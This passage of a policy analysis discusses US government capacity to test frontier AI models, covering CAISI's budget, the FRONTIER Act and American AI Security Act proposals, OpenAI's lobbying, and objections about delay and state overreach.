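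The Democrats won both chambers in November and will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their majorities should help CAISI's budget. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

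But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. They are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A bill to protect CAISI from the White House would therefore probably need Trump's signature. Extra money would be easier to agree on, since Kratsios has told Congress that the centre could use it.

Many Democrats also want stronger duties for developers. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which covers safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, and she may go ahead without her co-author, Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

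The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 10 November, would make government testing compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model.

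If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from endless delay, but a shortage of testers could make the legal power ineffective. If each review took ten testers one month and five developers each submitted two models at once, the NSA would need 100 testers to finish on time. Updates could add to the work, because the bill also covers models that developers have substantially modified.

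### OpenAI's support for a stronger CAISI

OpenAI has asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. One possible reason is that the company wants competent testing. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could run sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies.

The less generous reading is that OpenAI would rather deal with a friendly body that cannot block a release than with security officials. A strong voluntary centre could also give lawmakers a reason to put off compulsory testing.

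Both readings are probably partly true. OpenAI's motives matter less than the terms on which CAISI gets the money. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires policy that favours the industry over the public, and a bigger budget for government testers does not do that by itself. The confidentiality rules in H.R. 9363 come closer to meeting that definition. If OpenAI supported letting CAISI publish unwelcome findings without the developer's consent, that would reveal more about its motives.

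Relying on a developer's lobbying is also risky. If CAISI needed OpenAI's help each year to keep its budget, its managers would have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Multi-year funding would reduce this pressure.

### What money can supply

Public money would help much more with people and computing than with information and access.

| Input | What public money could supply | What would still need law or consent |
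|---|---|---|
| Information | Staff who know what to ask for; research on open-weight models | Training data, internal test results and details of unreleased models |
| Model access | Use of open-weight models and of closed models on sale | Unreleased models, private weights and versions without safeguards |
| Computing power | Hardware for open-weight models; tokens for long tests | Private hosting of closed models and freedom from usage limits |
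| People | Better pay, training and faster security checks | Exceptions to federal pay and citizenship rules |

The legal obstacles to hiring are the easiest for a government to remove because it sets the rules itself. Congress can raise a pay limit without any developer's agreement. H.R. 9363 would raise the limit for 15 people, a large change for a centre with 20 to 30 staff.

Money helps least with access to unreleased models. A government can pay for tokens once a model is on sale, but by then customers are already using it. Of the American proposals, only the compulsory NSA review would give the government a right to test before release. The British government would have to pass its own law to get the same right, and a company could respond by not offering a new model in the UK.

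### Objections to building public capacity

One objection is that the state will never keep up. The AP reports that government's ability to check AI systems has fallen behind their capabilities. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, points out that there is no standard way to test whether agents act safely. A test might record that an agent booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

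This problem affects private evaluators too. Somebody has to develop methods for checking every step an agent takes, and a public body can publish them for everyone to use. The speed of UK AISI's report on Mythos also suggests that public testers can keep pace with a new model.

The objection is stronger for budgets and laws. Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026), and the bill was still awaiting a vote on 1 December. If frontier models' hacking abilities double every four months, as UK AISI estimated, they grew about 2.6-fold in that time. Congress could partly make up for its slowness by giving the centre money it can carry over between years and letting it decide which dangers to test for.

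David Sacks has raised a different objection, that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation, whoever does the testing. Scientists, businesses and people defending computer networks would wait longer for a better model that may help them. Delay could also reduce the American lead over China. If that lead is 4 to 7 months, as UK AISI's estimate for open-weight models' hacking abilities suggests, a 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it.

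That estimate is probably too high, because a developer can keep working on its next model during the test. Testing can also begin before the developer has finished the model, and a larger staff can run several tests at once. An understaffed body is more likely to cause delay. The hold on GPT-5.6 shows that politicians can also delay a model without giving their own testers much of a role.

The third objection is that deep access to frontier models would make the state too powerful. Debates about budgets usually give this objection too little attention. The NSA hacks foreign networks, so it would have an obvious use for an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Officials could also threaten a company with a bad review to punish it for annoying the president, or to demand changes unrelated to safety.

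Secrecy makes such abuses harder to detect. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that the administration treats model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He argues that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain their decisions in public.

However, the restrictions on Mythos and Fable show that keeping testers weak would not remove this power. A well-staffed civilian body that publishes its findings would help courts, Congress and the companies challenge a decision that had no technical basis.

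Government access to models for testing still needs limits. A law could bar an agency that receives a model for a safety review from using it for surveillance or hacking. Where possible, testers could work on the developer's systems without taking a copy of the weights, and an inspector general could check the records of what they did.
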